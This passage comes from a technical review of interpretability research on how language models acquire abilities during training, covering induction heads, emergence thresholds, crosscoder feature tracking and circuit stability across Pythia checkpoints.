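Researchers can also follow the formation of a simple circuit in language models. If a text begins "fig owl tin fig owl", a model should use the repetition to predict "tin" next, even if these words never appeared together in its training data. An *induction head* is an attention head that makes this prediction, and it depends on another head in an earlier layer.

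The earlier head, the *previous-token head*, copies information from each word to the word after it. At "tin", it records that the preceding word was "owl". When the model reaches the second "owl", the induction head searches for a position recorded as "preceded by owl". It finds "tin" and raises the probability of that word.

Previous-token heads and induction heads pose a problem for any account of gradual training. Nanda and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on random sequences that contained a repeated stretch, and the network formed both kinds of head, even though neither is useful on such data until the other exists. The previous token alone does not help predict the next one, and an induction head has nothing to search for without a previous-token head.

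Nanda and colleagues consider whether one of the heads could first have developed for another purpose, but on random sequences there was no other purpose to serve. They also doubt that the network found the complete circuit by chance. They favour the explanation that weak versions of the parts are present from the start. A head that spreads its attention evenly over all earlier words passes on a little information about the previous word, and a rough induction head can already benefit from it. Any improvement in one head then makes improvement in the other more valuable, so both grow at an increasing rate. The slopes in the parity proofs reinforced one another in the same way. Nanda and colleagues offer this explanation as speculation, with only suggestive evidence.

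#### The abrupt change

In their 2022 study *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic examined when the circuit forms. They measured *in-context learning*, a model's use of earlier text to improve its predictions, by subtracting the loss at the 50th token of a passage from the loss at the 500th. A more negative result means the model gains more from the extra text. As Barez and colleagues recount, this score improved sharply between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. Induction heads formed during the same period, while the overall loss curve showed only a small bump.

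To test whether the circuit caused the improvement, Olsson and colleagues built the previous-token head's function into the attention calculation, so that one layer was enough for induction. One-layer models then showed the improvement, which they normally never do, and deeper models showed it earlier. This is evidence about what causes the improvement during training, which switching off a head in a finished model could not provide.

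Olsson and colleagues called their evidence strong and causal for small models made only of attention layers, but correlational for larger models that also have ordinary layers of neurons. The argument for the larger models depends heavily on timing, and Barez and colleagues say that other attention heads can specialise in the same window. Timing alone therefore cannot establish which of those heads caused the improvement.

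The circuit as a whole may also change more abruptly than its parts. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many heads gradually became induction-like, their contributions were largely additive, and only the combined result changed sharply.

#### Forecasting the circuit

Earlier research had identified the previous-token head as a precursor of induction, so Howe could use it to forecast induction in new runs. In five sets of Pythia checkpoints, the previous-token head was already well above its starting level at 1.07 billion tokens, when the models gained almost nothing from repetition. By about 2.1 billion tokens, the models had both induction heads and the ability to continue repeated sequences. OLMo 2 had a detectable previous-token head at 1 billion tokens but could not yet continue repeated sequences. It could at 21 billion, the next checkpoint Howe tested.

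Howe then trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds. The ability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, and the previous-token head crossed a fixed threshold about 975 steps earlier. When the head crossed early, the ability almost always appeared early too. A threshold on the training loss was equally good at ranking the runs, but the loss crossed it only about 50 steps before the ability appeared.

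The forecast gave false alarms in a language that Howe designed to cause them. In this language, the previous word helped to predict the next even without any repetition. Ten runs that could not develop induction still formed previous-token heads, and all ten triggered false alarms. These disappeared when the forecast also required an early rise in the ability itself at the same time as the previous-token head. Across 80 runs in different settings, the alarm typically came after about 84 per cent of the time needed for the ability to appear. After an alarm at step 5,000, the ability would therefore be expected near step 5,950.

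This partly answers the hindsight objection, because Howe fixed the forecasting rule before seeing the test runs, and it worked on three configurations that were not used to set it. But earlier researchers had to take finished models apart to find the previous-token head, and Howe limits the claim to small models and named capabilities with known forerunners. The work is also by a single researcher and mostly uses artificial languages. The trap also shows that a previous-token head is only one step towards induction, since training can produce the head for another reason and never produce the next step.

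#### Fading and replacement

A circuit can also form and then disappear during training. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), Aaditya Singh and colleagues trained transformers on artificial data that they could solve either by using examples in the input or by storing the answers in the weights. The networks first learned to use the examples, but as training continued they often switched to stored answers, while the training loss kept falling. Regularisation could make the networks keep using the examples for longer.

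The smallest Pythia model shows a partial loss too. Howe measured how strongly the model's best induction head attended to the correct earlier token. The score fell from 0.93 after the head formed to 0.36 at 67 billion tokens. This is one model, so the decline could be peculiar to that run.

Other heads may take over even when the model keeps the ability. In their 2025 study *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared induction heads with *function-vector heads*, whose activity represents the task that a few worked examples demonstrate, such as giving a word's opposite. They switched off each kind in 12 language models. Performance on tasks taught by a few examples depended mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in the larger models. Many of these heads had been induction heads earlier in training.

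Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction makes the later mechanism easier to learn. If they are right, an experiment on the finished model would understate the importance of induction heads. But a head's change of role shows only which role came first, not whether the first made the second easier to learn.

These results concern two different abilities that are both called in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues measured how much a longer passage lowers the loss, while Yin and Steinhardt measured accuracy on tasks taught by examples. Induction heads could matter greatly for the first ability and little for the second.

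### Capabilities that prompts do not reveal

So far, we have dated a capability to the training step at which a model first passes a test. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, show that this date can depend on how the model is asked. They trained image generators on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles. The generators received numbers specifying the colour and size to draw. The researchers tested whether the generators could draw small blue circles, a combination missing from the training data, and used a separate classifier to judge the results.

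With ordinary inputs, some of the five runs reached almost 100 per cent accuracy after about 8,000 steps, but others never did. Park and colleagues then tried two other methods on the same checkpoints. One added a component representing a concept, such as blue, to the network's internal activity. The other exaggerated the input by specifying a stronger blue than usual. Both worked in all five runs from about step 6,000.

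Several results suggest that the two interventions reveal an ability the network already has rather than supply it. Neither intervention worked on earlier checkpoints, and both began to work at nearly the same step. Park and colleagues also took the part of a successful final network that processes the input and placed it in earlier checkpoints. With checkpoints from about that same step onward, the combined networks could draw small blue circles from ordinary inputs. It seems that the network could already combine size and colour by then, and that it later learned mostly how to connect ordinary inputs to that ability.

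The gap was larger on photographs of faces. Park and colleagues left women wearing hats out of the training data, then prompted the model to generate them. Ordinary inputs did not produce these images within two million training steps, while interventions on the model's internal activity began to work at around step 500,000. Incomplete descriptions also widened the gap. When half of the descriptions of red triangles omitted the colour, exaggerated inputs produced blue triangles after about 1,000 steps, but ordinary inputs still failed in three of five runs after 2,000 steps.

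Park and colleagues contrast their result with grokking, where the rotation circuit grew slowly. In their networks, the ability appeared suddenly even under internal interventions. This evidence for a sudden internal change is inconclusive, because the classifier scored only the finished pictures. The internal representation of colour might have improved steadily until an intervention could produce a recognisable small blue circle. Still, some sudden gains may have no gradual change behind them.

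Any date given for a capability should therefore include the method of testing. For the small blue circles, the date is about step 6,000 with an intervention, and about step 8,000 or never with ordinary inputs. The later date is useful for judging what users could get from a checkpoint, and the earlier one for judging what the network had already learned. The choice of test can also change the order of the stages. If another ability appears at step 7,000 with ordinary inputs, it may have developed after the network could already combine size and colour at step 6,000, even though ordinary inputs would place it before the small blue circles and make it look like a possible foundation for them.

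## The order in which language models learn simpler and harder tasks

Nobody has worked out the mechanisms behind most of a language model's abilities, so researchers usually use test scores to estimate when the model learned them. They run the same tests on a series of public checkpoints and record when each score rises. This gives an order of learning, but the earlier abilities are not necessarily steps towards the later ones.

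### From common words to longer phrases

The word-counting predictors that language models resemble early in training are called *n-gram models*. An n-gram model predicts a word from the n − 1 words before it:

P(word | previous n − 1 words) = count of the whole sequence / count of the previous n − 1 words.

If "of" occurs 1,000 times in a text and "of the" 250 times, a two-word model gives "the" a probability of 0.25 after "of".

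In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, the study that Trott recounts, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) trained a small transformer five times and saved 222 checkpoints of each run. At step 100, 99.8 per cent of the tokens the models generated were "the", a comma or a full stop. By step 1,000, after 33 million tokens of training, 86.5 per cent of their completions contained "of the first". By step 10,000, they mostly wrote coherent sentences. The models learned the frequencies of single words before those of longer phrases, as Trott describes, and this order held up to phrases of five words.

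Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, found the same sequence in 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They tested transformers and two other designs, Mamba and RWKV, though they tested the other two only in small models trained on about 2 billion tokens. They tried to predict the probability each model gave a word from three quantities: how common the word is, how likely it is given the four words before it, and how close its meaning is to the words before it. When the models' probabilities most resembled word frequencies, a weighted sum of the three explained 86 to 98 per cent of the variation. The share later fell, most in the largest models, but it stayed at half or more. In this last period, the largest models also began to outperform the smaller ones on standard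 benchmarks, which suggests that their predictions had come to reflect more complex cues.

The early stages leave traces. Even late in training, the models gave common words more probability than five-word counts would justify.

Michaelov and colleagues think next-word prediction itself may be the decisive cause, because three model designs and two text collections produced the same stages. Chang and colleagues' data point to frequency in particular, since a token's frequency accounted for 76 per cent of the variation in when the models learned it. This makes it harder to attribute the order of learning to the simplicity of the tasks, because simple tasks are often common too. A model may learn to copy before it learns to translate because copying is easier, or merely because ordinary text contains more repetition than translation.

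### Folding a protein

Some stages of training do not match any component task a person would have thought to list. In *OpenFold*, Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) rebuilt and retrained AlphaFold2, a DeepMind network that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. They examined the shapes it predicted during training and found that it learned the spatial dimensions one after another. Independent training runs tended to start with a one-dimensional version of the structure, according to the review *Deep learning for protein structure prediction and design*.

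A calculation shows why such a stage could be useful. Suppose the atoms of a long, flattish protein have variances of 9, 4 and 1 along its three axes. A prediction that places every atom correctly along the longest axis and leaves the other two coordinates at zero accounts for 9/14, or 64 per cent, of the squared distances from the centre. Getting the second axis right as well raises this to 93 per cent. (OpenFold's measure of error is more complicated.) But a biologist dividing protein folding into easier tasks would be unlikely to propose predicting positions along a single axis first.

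OpenFold also learned the categories of local structure, such as helices and sheets, one after another, but neither of these two shapes seems to be a strict precondition for learning the other. Ahdritz and colleagues trained one network on proteins with hardly any sheets and another on proteins with hardly any helices. The first predicted the helices of a test protein accurately, and the second did reasonably well on a protein made mostly of sheets. However, each training set still contained a few examples of the rarer shape.

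### Ninety-one tasks

Researchers can also choose the component tasks beforehand and see when a model learns each one. Emmy Liu and co-authors did this in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, published in April 2026. Their *Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis* is that models learn skills in a stable order, with components before the tasks built from them, even though nobody sorts the training text by difficulty.

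They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, turning "run" into "running", naming a country's capital and translating a word. They then chained simple tasks into 38 composite ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", or translating "hola" into English and spelling the result backwards, as "olleh". An answer counted as correct only if it matched exactly. They tested about 20 checkpoints of each model from the first trillion tokens of training, or from all 300 billion for Pythia. In the main results, a task *emerges* at the first checkpoint where accuracy exceeds 80 per cent.

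To compare two models, they ranked the tasks by when they emerged and calculated Spearman's rank correlation. If no tasks are tied, this is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of tasks and d is the difference between a task's positions in the two rankings. Identical orders give 1, and unrelated orders give about 0. If two models learn five tasks in the same order, except that two neighbouring pairs have swapped places, ρ is .8.

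Across 45 pairs of models, the correlation averaged .81 and ranged from .64 to .93. (There are nine models according to the text but ten in the table, and ten models make 45 pairs.) The lowest correlation was between the smallest model, Pythia 410M, and one of the largest, OLMo 2 13B. The two LLM360 models, one trained mostly on natural language and the other with much more code, had a correlation of .87.

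Every model learned early to copy and to answer simple questions about pronouns. Changing lowercase letters to capitals and back came next, followed by word forms such as plurals. Translation and other tasks that need knowledge came later, and multistep arithmetic was among the last.

Language models show a similar pattern in school mathematics. According to the summary in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Mishra, Poesia and Goodman (2025) found in *From Next-Token to Mathematics* that mathematical skills emerge in an order correlated with the human curriculum, although the training data came in random order. A school curriculum puts many skills after the ones they build on, but it also starts with easy and common problems. The correlation alone therefore can't show whether the order in which a model learns depends on prerequisites, difficulty or how common the problems are.

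### Composites that came before their components

If a composite depends on its components, it should emerge no earlier than they do. This held in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 cases the composite emerged before one of its components, and in 3 it emerged before both. The paper does not define a case, and it lists only 38 composites. If each case is a composite and two components, a random order would put the composite last about a third of the time and first about a third of the time. The actual shares were 71 and 4 per cent, so the order is far from random.

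The figure of 54 may still be too high. It includes ties, which occur whenever a model learns two tasks between the same two checkpoints. Twelve of the composites end with spelling a word backwards, and models usually scored zero on these throughout training, so they could not have learned the composite before its components.

An inversion is less surprising when the composite task requires less than its component. To give the first letter of the French for "hello", a model needs only the b, while the component task requires the whole word "bonjour". Another composite task is to reverse a word and give the first letter of the result. That is the last letter of the original word, so a model can answer without reversing anything. The list of components records how a person built the task, and the model may solve it another way. Emmy Liu and co-authors say explicitly that their list is not a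 claim about the model's internal steps.

Other inversions may come from differences between the tests. All three composite tasks that models learned before both of their components involve the first-letter task. In the paper's example of that task, the model has to give the first letter of a sentence, while the composites start from a single word. A model might learn to do this for words long before it can for sentences. Some of the tests are also small. The capital-letter test has 26 questions, so one answer changes the score by almost four percentage points.

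An inversion can refute the claim that a model must pass the component test first. But neither an inversion nor the expected order shows whether the composite and the component share an internal step. The column-adder, for instance, detects carries but could not answer a question about them. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) found that finished models solve some composites by going through the intermediate answer and others directly. Explaining a composite by its components therefore requires establishing which way the model solves it.

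#### Predicting a composite's learning curve

Emmy Liu and co-authors also tried to predict how a composite's accuracy would develop from the accuracy of other tasks. For each task, they extracted a vector from the model's internal activity on prompts that it answered correctly. The predicted accuracy of the composite at step t was a weighted sum of the other tasks' accuracies at the same step,

â(t) = Σ w_i a_i(t),

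where the weights w_i depend on how similar the tasks' vectors are.

When the sum included both simple tasks and the other composites, the predictions were off by about 11 percentage points, averaged over nine models. With simple tasks alone, the error grew in every model, to an average of 24 points. The shape of the predicted curves was less affected. Their squared correlation with the actual curves, which ignores whether a predicted curve is too high or too low throughout, fell in seven models but rose slightly in two. The components therefore help somewhat to predict when a composite improves, but much less to predict how well the model ends up doing it. Since including other composites reduced the error, composites seem to share something that their components lack.

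The predictions use the other tasks' scores from the same training step, and computing the composite task's vector requires a model that already gets some of that task's prompts right. The predictions therefore do not forecast an ability that a model has yet to acquire.

### Jumps that come from the score

Exact-match scoring can make steady learning look sudden. If an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

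| Probability for each token | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|
| .50 | .001 |
| .80 | .11 |
| .90 | .35 |
| .95 | .60 |
| .98 | .82 |

The exact-match score rises from almost 0 to about .11 as p rises from .50 to .80, then gains almost .50 more as p rises to .95. Someone who saw only this score might think the model had suddenly learned the task.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many reported jumps in ability result from all-or-nothing scoring. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers to arithmetic problems, the improvement became smooth. They compared models of different sizes, but the same reasoning applies to successive checkpoints of one model.

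Some replies accept the calculation but dispute how much it implies. A sum with nine correct digits out of ten is still wrong, so exact match may be the right score for anyone who wants to use the answer. Du and co-authors reported in 2024 that on some tasks, models stay at chance level until their pretraining loss falls below a certain value, even when the scoring is continuous.

The sudden changes in Chang and colleagues' single-token curves are harder to attribute to the scoring method. They measured surprisal, the loss on a single token expressed in bits. Surprisal is continuous and covers only one token, so small errors don't multiply. It still rose and fell suddenly for many tokens, and the curve for a given token looked much the same in all five runs. The logarithm does exaggerate changes in very small probabilities, since a rise from .0001 to .001 lowers surprisal by 3.3 bits without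 making the model any better in practice.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra found that a smooth overall loss curve can also hide sudden gains in particular skills, which become visible when researchers separate the loss by type of example. Biderman and colleagues cited this result in 2026 as a reason to look beyond the overall loss. Michaelov and colleagues had accepted in 2025 that learning is gradual by some measures, while citing sudden changes in behaviour and in parts of the network. A jump in one score and a smooth average are therefore both weak evidence about what happened inside the model.

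Emmy Liu and co-authors avoid part of this dispute by using only the order in which tasks emerge, not how sharply they emerge. But the choice of score can affect the order too. With a threshold of 80 per cent, a one-token answer passes when p reaches .80, while a ten-token answer passes only when p reaches about .98. If a model improved at the same rate on the tokens of both answers, the task with the short answer would emerge first. Models probably split "GNINNUR" into more tokens than "running". Part of the apparent progress from components to composites could therefore arise because the composites have longer answers.

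### Thresholds and the spacing of checkpoints

The agreement between models depends heavily on how one defines emergence. Besides fixed thresholds, Emmy Liu and co-authors tried relative ones, under which a task counts as emerged when a model reaches a given fraction of its own best score.

| Definition of emergence | Mean correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent accuracy | .86 | .60 to .96 |
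| 80 per cent accuracy at three checkpoints in a row | .79 | .60 to .96 |
| half of the model's best score | .53 | .09 to .87 |
| 80 per cent of the model's best score | .50 | .08 to .77 |

They attribute the drop to weak models that reach a relative threshold while still performing badly at the task. A model whose best accuracy on a translation task is 5 per cent reaches 80 per cent of its best at 4 per cent accuracy, perhaps very early in training. Chang and colleagues ran into the same problem. They counted a token as learned once its surprisal had fallen halfway from chance to its lowest value. Of the 122 tokens that seemed to be learned earliest even though their contexts made them very unlikely, 96 per cent never improved on chance by more than 5 per cent.

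Fixed thresholds have a different weakness. Emmy Liu and co-authors tie all the tasks that a model never learned at the end of its ranking, which can inflate the correlation between models. Suppose two models learn the same 60 of 100 tasks in unrelated orders. Their rank correlation would still be about .77, because they agree on which 40 tasks come last. The averages don't show how much of the .81 comes from such agreement, but recalculating the correlation with only the tasks that both models learned would.

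Even for one model, the order can depend on the accuracy threshold for counting a task as learned. For example, accuracy on a component task might reach 50 per cent at the second checkpoint but 80 per cent only at the eighth, while accuracy on the composite task stays low until the fourth checkpoint and reaches 85 per cent at the fifth. The component is learned first if the threshold is 50 per cent, but the composite is learned first if it is 80 per cent.

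Widely spaced checkpoints miss part of the order in which a model learns tasks. The paper gives the spacing as roughly 20 billion tokens, although 20 evenly spaced checkpoints in a trillion tokens would be 50 billion apart. In Howe's tests, Pythia models could continue repeated sequences by the time they had trained on about 2 billion tokens. Copying would therefore probably appear at the first trained checkpoint together with anything else the model learned soon afterwards. The stages of word statistics would have ended long before that checkpoint.

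Evenly spaced checkpoints could miss much of what a model learns early in training. OpenFold, for example, reached about 90 per cent of its final accuracy in 3 per cent of its training time. To avoid this problem, Chang and colleagues increased the gap between checkpoints as training progressed, from 100 steps at the start to 25,000 at step 1,000,000. After the earliest steps, each gap is about 2.5 per cent of the training so far.

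### Whether the later ability used the earlier one

Models can learn two tasks in a consistent order even when neither task depends on the other. Suppose a model's accuracy rises from zero by two percentage points per checkpoint on one task and by one point on another. It reaches 50 per cent on the first task at checkpoint 25 and on the second at checkpoint 50. Every model trained this way would show the same order, although accuracy on both tasks improves from the start. As Chang and colleagues recount, Evanson and co-authors found in 2023 that different models also acquire grammatical abilities in a similar order, but that most of these abilities improve in parallel from the beginning of training.

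Chang and colleagues argue that other abilities do depend on earlier learning. Their runs used different starting weights and text orders, but the same tokens showed sudden changes at similar points in training. The text being processed at that moment can't be the cause, so something about the model's state must have made the change possible. This is a good argument, but it doesn't establish which earlier ability was needed, or even that there was one. Barak and colleagues' parity networks also improved suddenly after a fairly consistent delay, without first learning any simpler version of the task.

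The account of word statistics has a similar gap. Michaelov and colleagues cite evidence that attention heads that continue patterns in the current text, such as induction heads, appear only after a model has learned the word sequences of its training data. They add that the exact relationship between the two is unknown. Learning common sequences might supply parts that the heads use, or it might come first only because it lowers the loss faster.

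Researchers can test directly whether a model uses a particular part at a given checkpoint by switching that part off. In the smallest Pythia model, Trott and a colleague found attention heads that began to connect "lamb" with "marinated" at about the time the model began to separate the senses of words like "lamb". Trott points out that this timing doesn't show that the heads produce the ability. When they switched the heads off, performance fell at checkpoints where the model already had the ability, and earlier checkpoints were unaffected. The model kept some of the ability without the heads, so this is evidence that the trained model relies partly on them. To find out whether the model could have learned the ability without first learning another, researchers would have to change the training, for example by imposing a different order of tasks.

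## Tracking features and circuits across a language model's checkpoints

Test scores can show when an ability appears, and switching off part of a model can show whether the model relies on that part at a given checkpoint. To follow the part through training, a researcher must also recognise it at both step 1,000 and step 100,000, even though the weights have changed. This is hard because a feature is usually a direction in the model's internal activity, and different checkpoints may use different directions. As Barez and colleagues explain, a feature found at one checkpoint therefore has no automatic counterpart at another.

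### One dictionary for many checkpoints

Language models seem to represent more features than they have neurons by giving features slightly overlapping directions. Researchers often separate the features with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rebuilds each pattern of activity from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. If they fitted a separate dictionary to each checkpoint, nothing would show which entry in one dictionary matches which entry in the next.

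Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, used a *crosscoder*, which fits one dictionary to many checkpoints at once. They ran the same text through 32 checkpoints of a model and recorded the activity in a middle layer of each. From all 32 recordings, the crosscoder computes a single list of feature strengths f_i(x) for each token x, most of them zero. It then rebuilds the activity at each checkpoint c separately:

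activity at c ≈ Σ f_i(x) d_i(c) + constant(c),

where d_i(c) is the direction of feature i at that checkpoint. All the checkpoints share the strengths, but each has its own directions. A feature therefore keeps its identity because the same text activates it, even if its direction changes.

The length of d_i(c), called the decoder norm, shows when the feature formed. While fitting the dictionary, Ge and colleagues penalised large values of f_i(x) × ‖d_i(c)‖, summed over all features and checkpoints. Suppose a feature responds to plural subjects, which the model does not yet represent at step 0. Any length at step 0 would increase the penalty and make the rebuilt activity less accurate, so fitting pushes that length towards zero. If the length is still near zero at step 512 but large at step 2,000, the feature formed between those steps.

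To check this reading, Ge and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect from a checkpoint's activations whether a given feature was active. The classifiers tended to make smaller errors where the decoder norm was larger, with an average correlation of −.87.

#### The turning point near step 1,000

Ge and colleagues applied the method to two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, using all 20 checkpoints before step 10,000 and 12 later ones. Some features already existed in the random starting weights. They weakened and recovered around step 128, then slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens, and reached their greatest length at various later points. Some grew gradually and others appeared abruptly.

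The directions changed at about the same time. For most features, the direction before step 1,000 was almost at right angles to the direction afterwards. The new direction then rotated slowly for the rest of training. Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, so the speed of this change is uncertain.

Most features lasted once they had formed. Ge and colleagues found them at more than 60 per cent of the 32 checkpoints, close to the maximum for a feature that forms at step 1,000. Such a feature is present at 21 checkpoints, or 66 per cent, if it survives to the end.

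The turning point came as the models finished learning the frequencies of single words and word pairs, so Ge and colleagues divide training into a statistical phase and a feature-learning phase. This division fits the n-gram results of Chang and colleagues and helps explain why the loss can fall quickly before most features exist.

The evidence that simple features come before complex ones is weaker. Ge and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, rate the complexity of 100 features from 1 to 5. The correlation between a feature's rating and the time it peaked was .31, so the ratings account for only about a tenth of the variation in timing.

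In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token mostly appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Ge and colleagues consider this consistent with the fact that induction heads depend on previous-token heads. But the Pythia models that Howe tested could already continue repeated sequences by about step 1,000. Most of the induction features may therefore have refined an existing ability, and probably did not contribute to its first appearance.

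#### From features to task performance

Ge and colleagues also tested whether the features affected what the model could do. One task was subject-verb agreement. After "The teachers near the desk", the model should prefer "are" to "is". They measured this preference by the difference m between the scores that the model gave the two verbs, and estimated the contribution of each feature as

[f_i(x) − f_i(x′)] × (slope of m with respect to f_i),

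where x′ is a version of the input with the grammatical number changed. They averaged the slope over ten points between the two inputs, because the slope at a single point can be misleading.

Features for plural nouns contributed first. Later, the model also used features that detect phrases such as "near the desk" and mark where they end. Three of these later features were each the largest contributor at different points in training. At checkpoints throughout training, Ge and colleagues found that removing a few dozen of the most important features sharply reduced performance, while keeping only a few dozen preserved most of it.

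The method worked less well on *indirect object identification*, in which the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Removing the top features hurt performance, but keeping only those features did not restore it. Ge and colleagues suggest that the task requires more features to interact.

These removals show what each checkpoint uses, but not whether the plural-noun features helped the phrase features to form.

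The dictionary itself can also create apparent breaks. Using a dictionary of 6,144 entries, Ge and colleagues found three features that all responded to long stretches of repeated text. Each existed for only part of training, and the next appeared as the previous one vanished. With 98,304 entries, they found eight features for the same concept. A sequence of replacements may therefore be one concept that the crosscoder has split into successive features. Ge and colleagues say such splitting is rare and mostly affects features active in many contexts. They add that the pieces respond to slightly different text, so some of the splitting may reflect the model actually refining the concept.

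### The same method in different attention heads

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues tracked circuits rather than single features. They studied indirect object identification and three other simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, they estimated how much performance would change if a connection carried activity from a misleading sentence, such as one in which Mary gave the drink. They then searched for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80 per cent of the model's performance.

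In Pythia 160M, the finished circuit for choosing "Mary" has three steps. Induction heads respond to the repetition of "John". *S-inhibition heads* use this information to steer later heads away from the repeated name. *Name-mover heads* then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of "John".

The heads in these roles changed during training. In Pythia 160M, one head became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion, a tenth of the way through training, but the model kept the ability. Late in training, the same model's main *successor head*, which raises the probability of the next item in a series such as the days of the week, also lost its role, just as another head took up the behaviour. Tigges and colleagues suggest that the model may compensate automatically for changes in its heads, but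 they do not establish how.

To find out whether the method had changed too, they measured the importance of each step:

share = effect of disabling the named heads / effect of disabling every part that could influence that step.

For example, suppose disabling all the earlier heads that feed the name-movers lowers the score gap between "Mary" and "John" by 2.0, and disabling only the S-inhibition heads lowers it by 1.4. The S-inhibition heads then have a share of 70 per cent. In models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the shares were generally above 50 per cent, and those of the name-mover and copy-suppression heads were above 70 per cent. The shares did not shift dramatically when individual heads changed roles.

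Tigges and colleagues identified the model's method at the end of training and then looked for it at earlier checkpoints. A low share would have suggested that the model was doing something else, without showing what. They began measuring only once every type of head was present, so the result concerns how the method persisted, not how it arose. With a share just above 50 per cent, the model could also be using other routes. Tigges and colleagues caution that harder tasks may allow more varied methods, and that all their models belong to one family.

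### At what level a series is continuous

Whether this history is continuous depends on how one describes it. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps. The set of name-mover heads changes abruptly at 30 billion tokens, but the three-step method continues without a break once it has formed.

Tigges and colleagues also measured the overlap between the parts of a circuit at different checkpoints:

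overlap = number of parts in both circuits / number of parts in either.

If two circuits have 40 parts each and share 30, they have 50 distinct parts between them, so their overlap is 30/50, or 0.6. The overlap was generally higher and steadier in larger models. But the circuit for choosing a pronoun to match a name changed considerably even late in training, while performance on the task stayed roughly level.

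A vague enough description will make any series of checkpoints look continuous. "The model prefers the right name" remains true even as the heads involved change, but it doesn't explain how the model chooses the name. The three-step description is more useful because it can be tested. For instance, if it is correct, disabling the S-inhibition heads should make the name-movers attend less to "Mary" and more to "John".

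The right level also depends on the claim. Suppose a network trained to add learns to carry by step 6,000, and carry detection then moves from one group of neurons to another between steps 8,000 and 9,000. An account of how the network learned to carry can leave out the move, but an account of why the second group detects carries in the finished network needs to include it, along with evidence about whether the first group helped the second take over.

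The crosscoder results raise the same issue for features. Around step 1,000, a feature may respond to the same text as before but point in an almost unrelated direction. If we define a feature by the text that activates it, this is still the same feature. But later layers detect a feature by its direction, so they would have to adjust before they could use it as they did before.

In a circuit that retrieves facts, the connections may settle before the weights do. Kendiukhov describes research in which models were given new facts during continued pretraining. The connections in the circuits that retrieve those facts changed rapidly at first, then stayed mostly the same while training adjusted the weights. A researcher who started with the later checkpoints could follow one circuit to the end but would not see it form.

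### Splitting the loss

A circuit study begins with a chosen task. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, tried to find skills without listing them first. They started from the loss on individual examples, since an average over many examples can hide sudden changes. If a model learns 100 skills at different times, and each abruptly lowers the average loss by 0.02, the average loss falls by 2 in total, along a curve that looks almost smooth.

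Examples whose loss falls at the same point in training may depend on the same skill, so one can group examples by the shape of their loss curves. But an example may depend on several skills. In "478+356=834", predicting the tens digit requires both adding 7 and 5 and carrying from the units, so the digit's loss curve combines the learning of both skills.

To separate them, Kangaslahti and colleagues also divided each change in the loss among directions in the space of weights. For one example, the part due to movement along a direction b is roughly

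(slope of the loss along b) × (distance the weights moved along b),

plus a correction for curvature. The LCA method had earlier divided the loss among individual weights. Kangaslahti and colleagues chose directions in which the loss surface curved most steeply at successive checkpoints, with each new direction at right angles to the earlier ones. They added up the changes over training, which gave every example a separate curve for each direction, and grouped the curves within each direction. They call the method POLCA.

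They tested it on a small transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers, recording the loss every 20 steps. The table compares the groups that different curves produced.

| Curves used for grouping | Highest share of carries in any group | Share of groups with a late breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on each example | .51 | 0 |
| Change in that loss | .52 | 0 |
| LCA (individual weights) | .79 | .02 |
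| POLCA (chosen directions) | .97 | .36 |

Grouping by the ordinary loss separated the digit places fairly well, because the network learned them at different times, but it did not separate digits that needed a carry from those that did not. With POLCA, one of the first two directions produced a group in which 90 per cent of the digits needed a carry.

The table probably exaggerates POLCA's advantage, because POLCA regroups the examples for every direction and so has more chances to produce one nearly pure group. For the last column, Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the point where a curve accelerates most, and count it as hidden if the group's average date falls after step 1,000, when the ordinary loss has flattened. Even a smooth curve has such a point, so the column, despite its heading, measures only how late the changes came. The evidence that they were sudden comes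 from the shapes of the plotted curves.

The method also found groups in a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Of 26 directions that lowered the average loss, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group consisted of places where the model had to predict "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the loss for noun phrases that rename the noun before them moved opposite to the loss for similar phrases, such as items in a list, so the changes partly cancel in the average.

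No one had to name these skills before the grouping, but people chose the final labels by looking at typical examples. A group shows only that certain examples improved together along one direction, not which circuit carries the one or whether carrying depended on an earlier skill.

POLCA would be hard to use on the public checkpoints of larger models. Most Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so a change that took 100 steps would usually fall between two of them. Finding the directions also takes a lot of computation. Kangaslahti and colleagues consider the best choice of directions an open question, because a direction of high curvature may combine several concepts.

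### The shape of the loss surface

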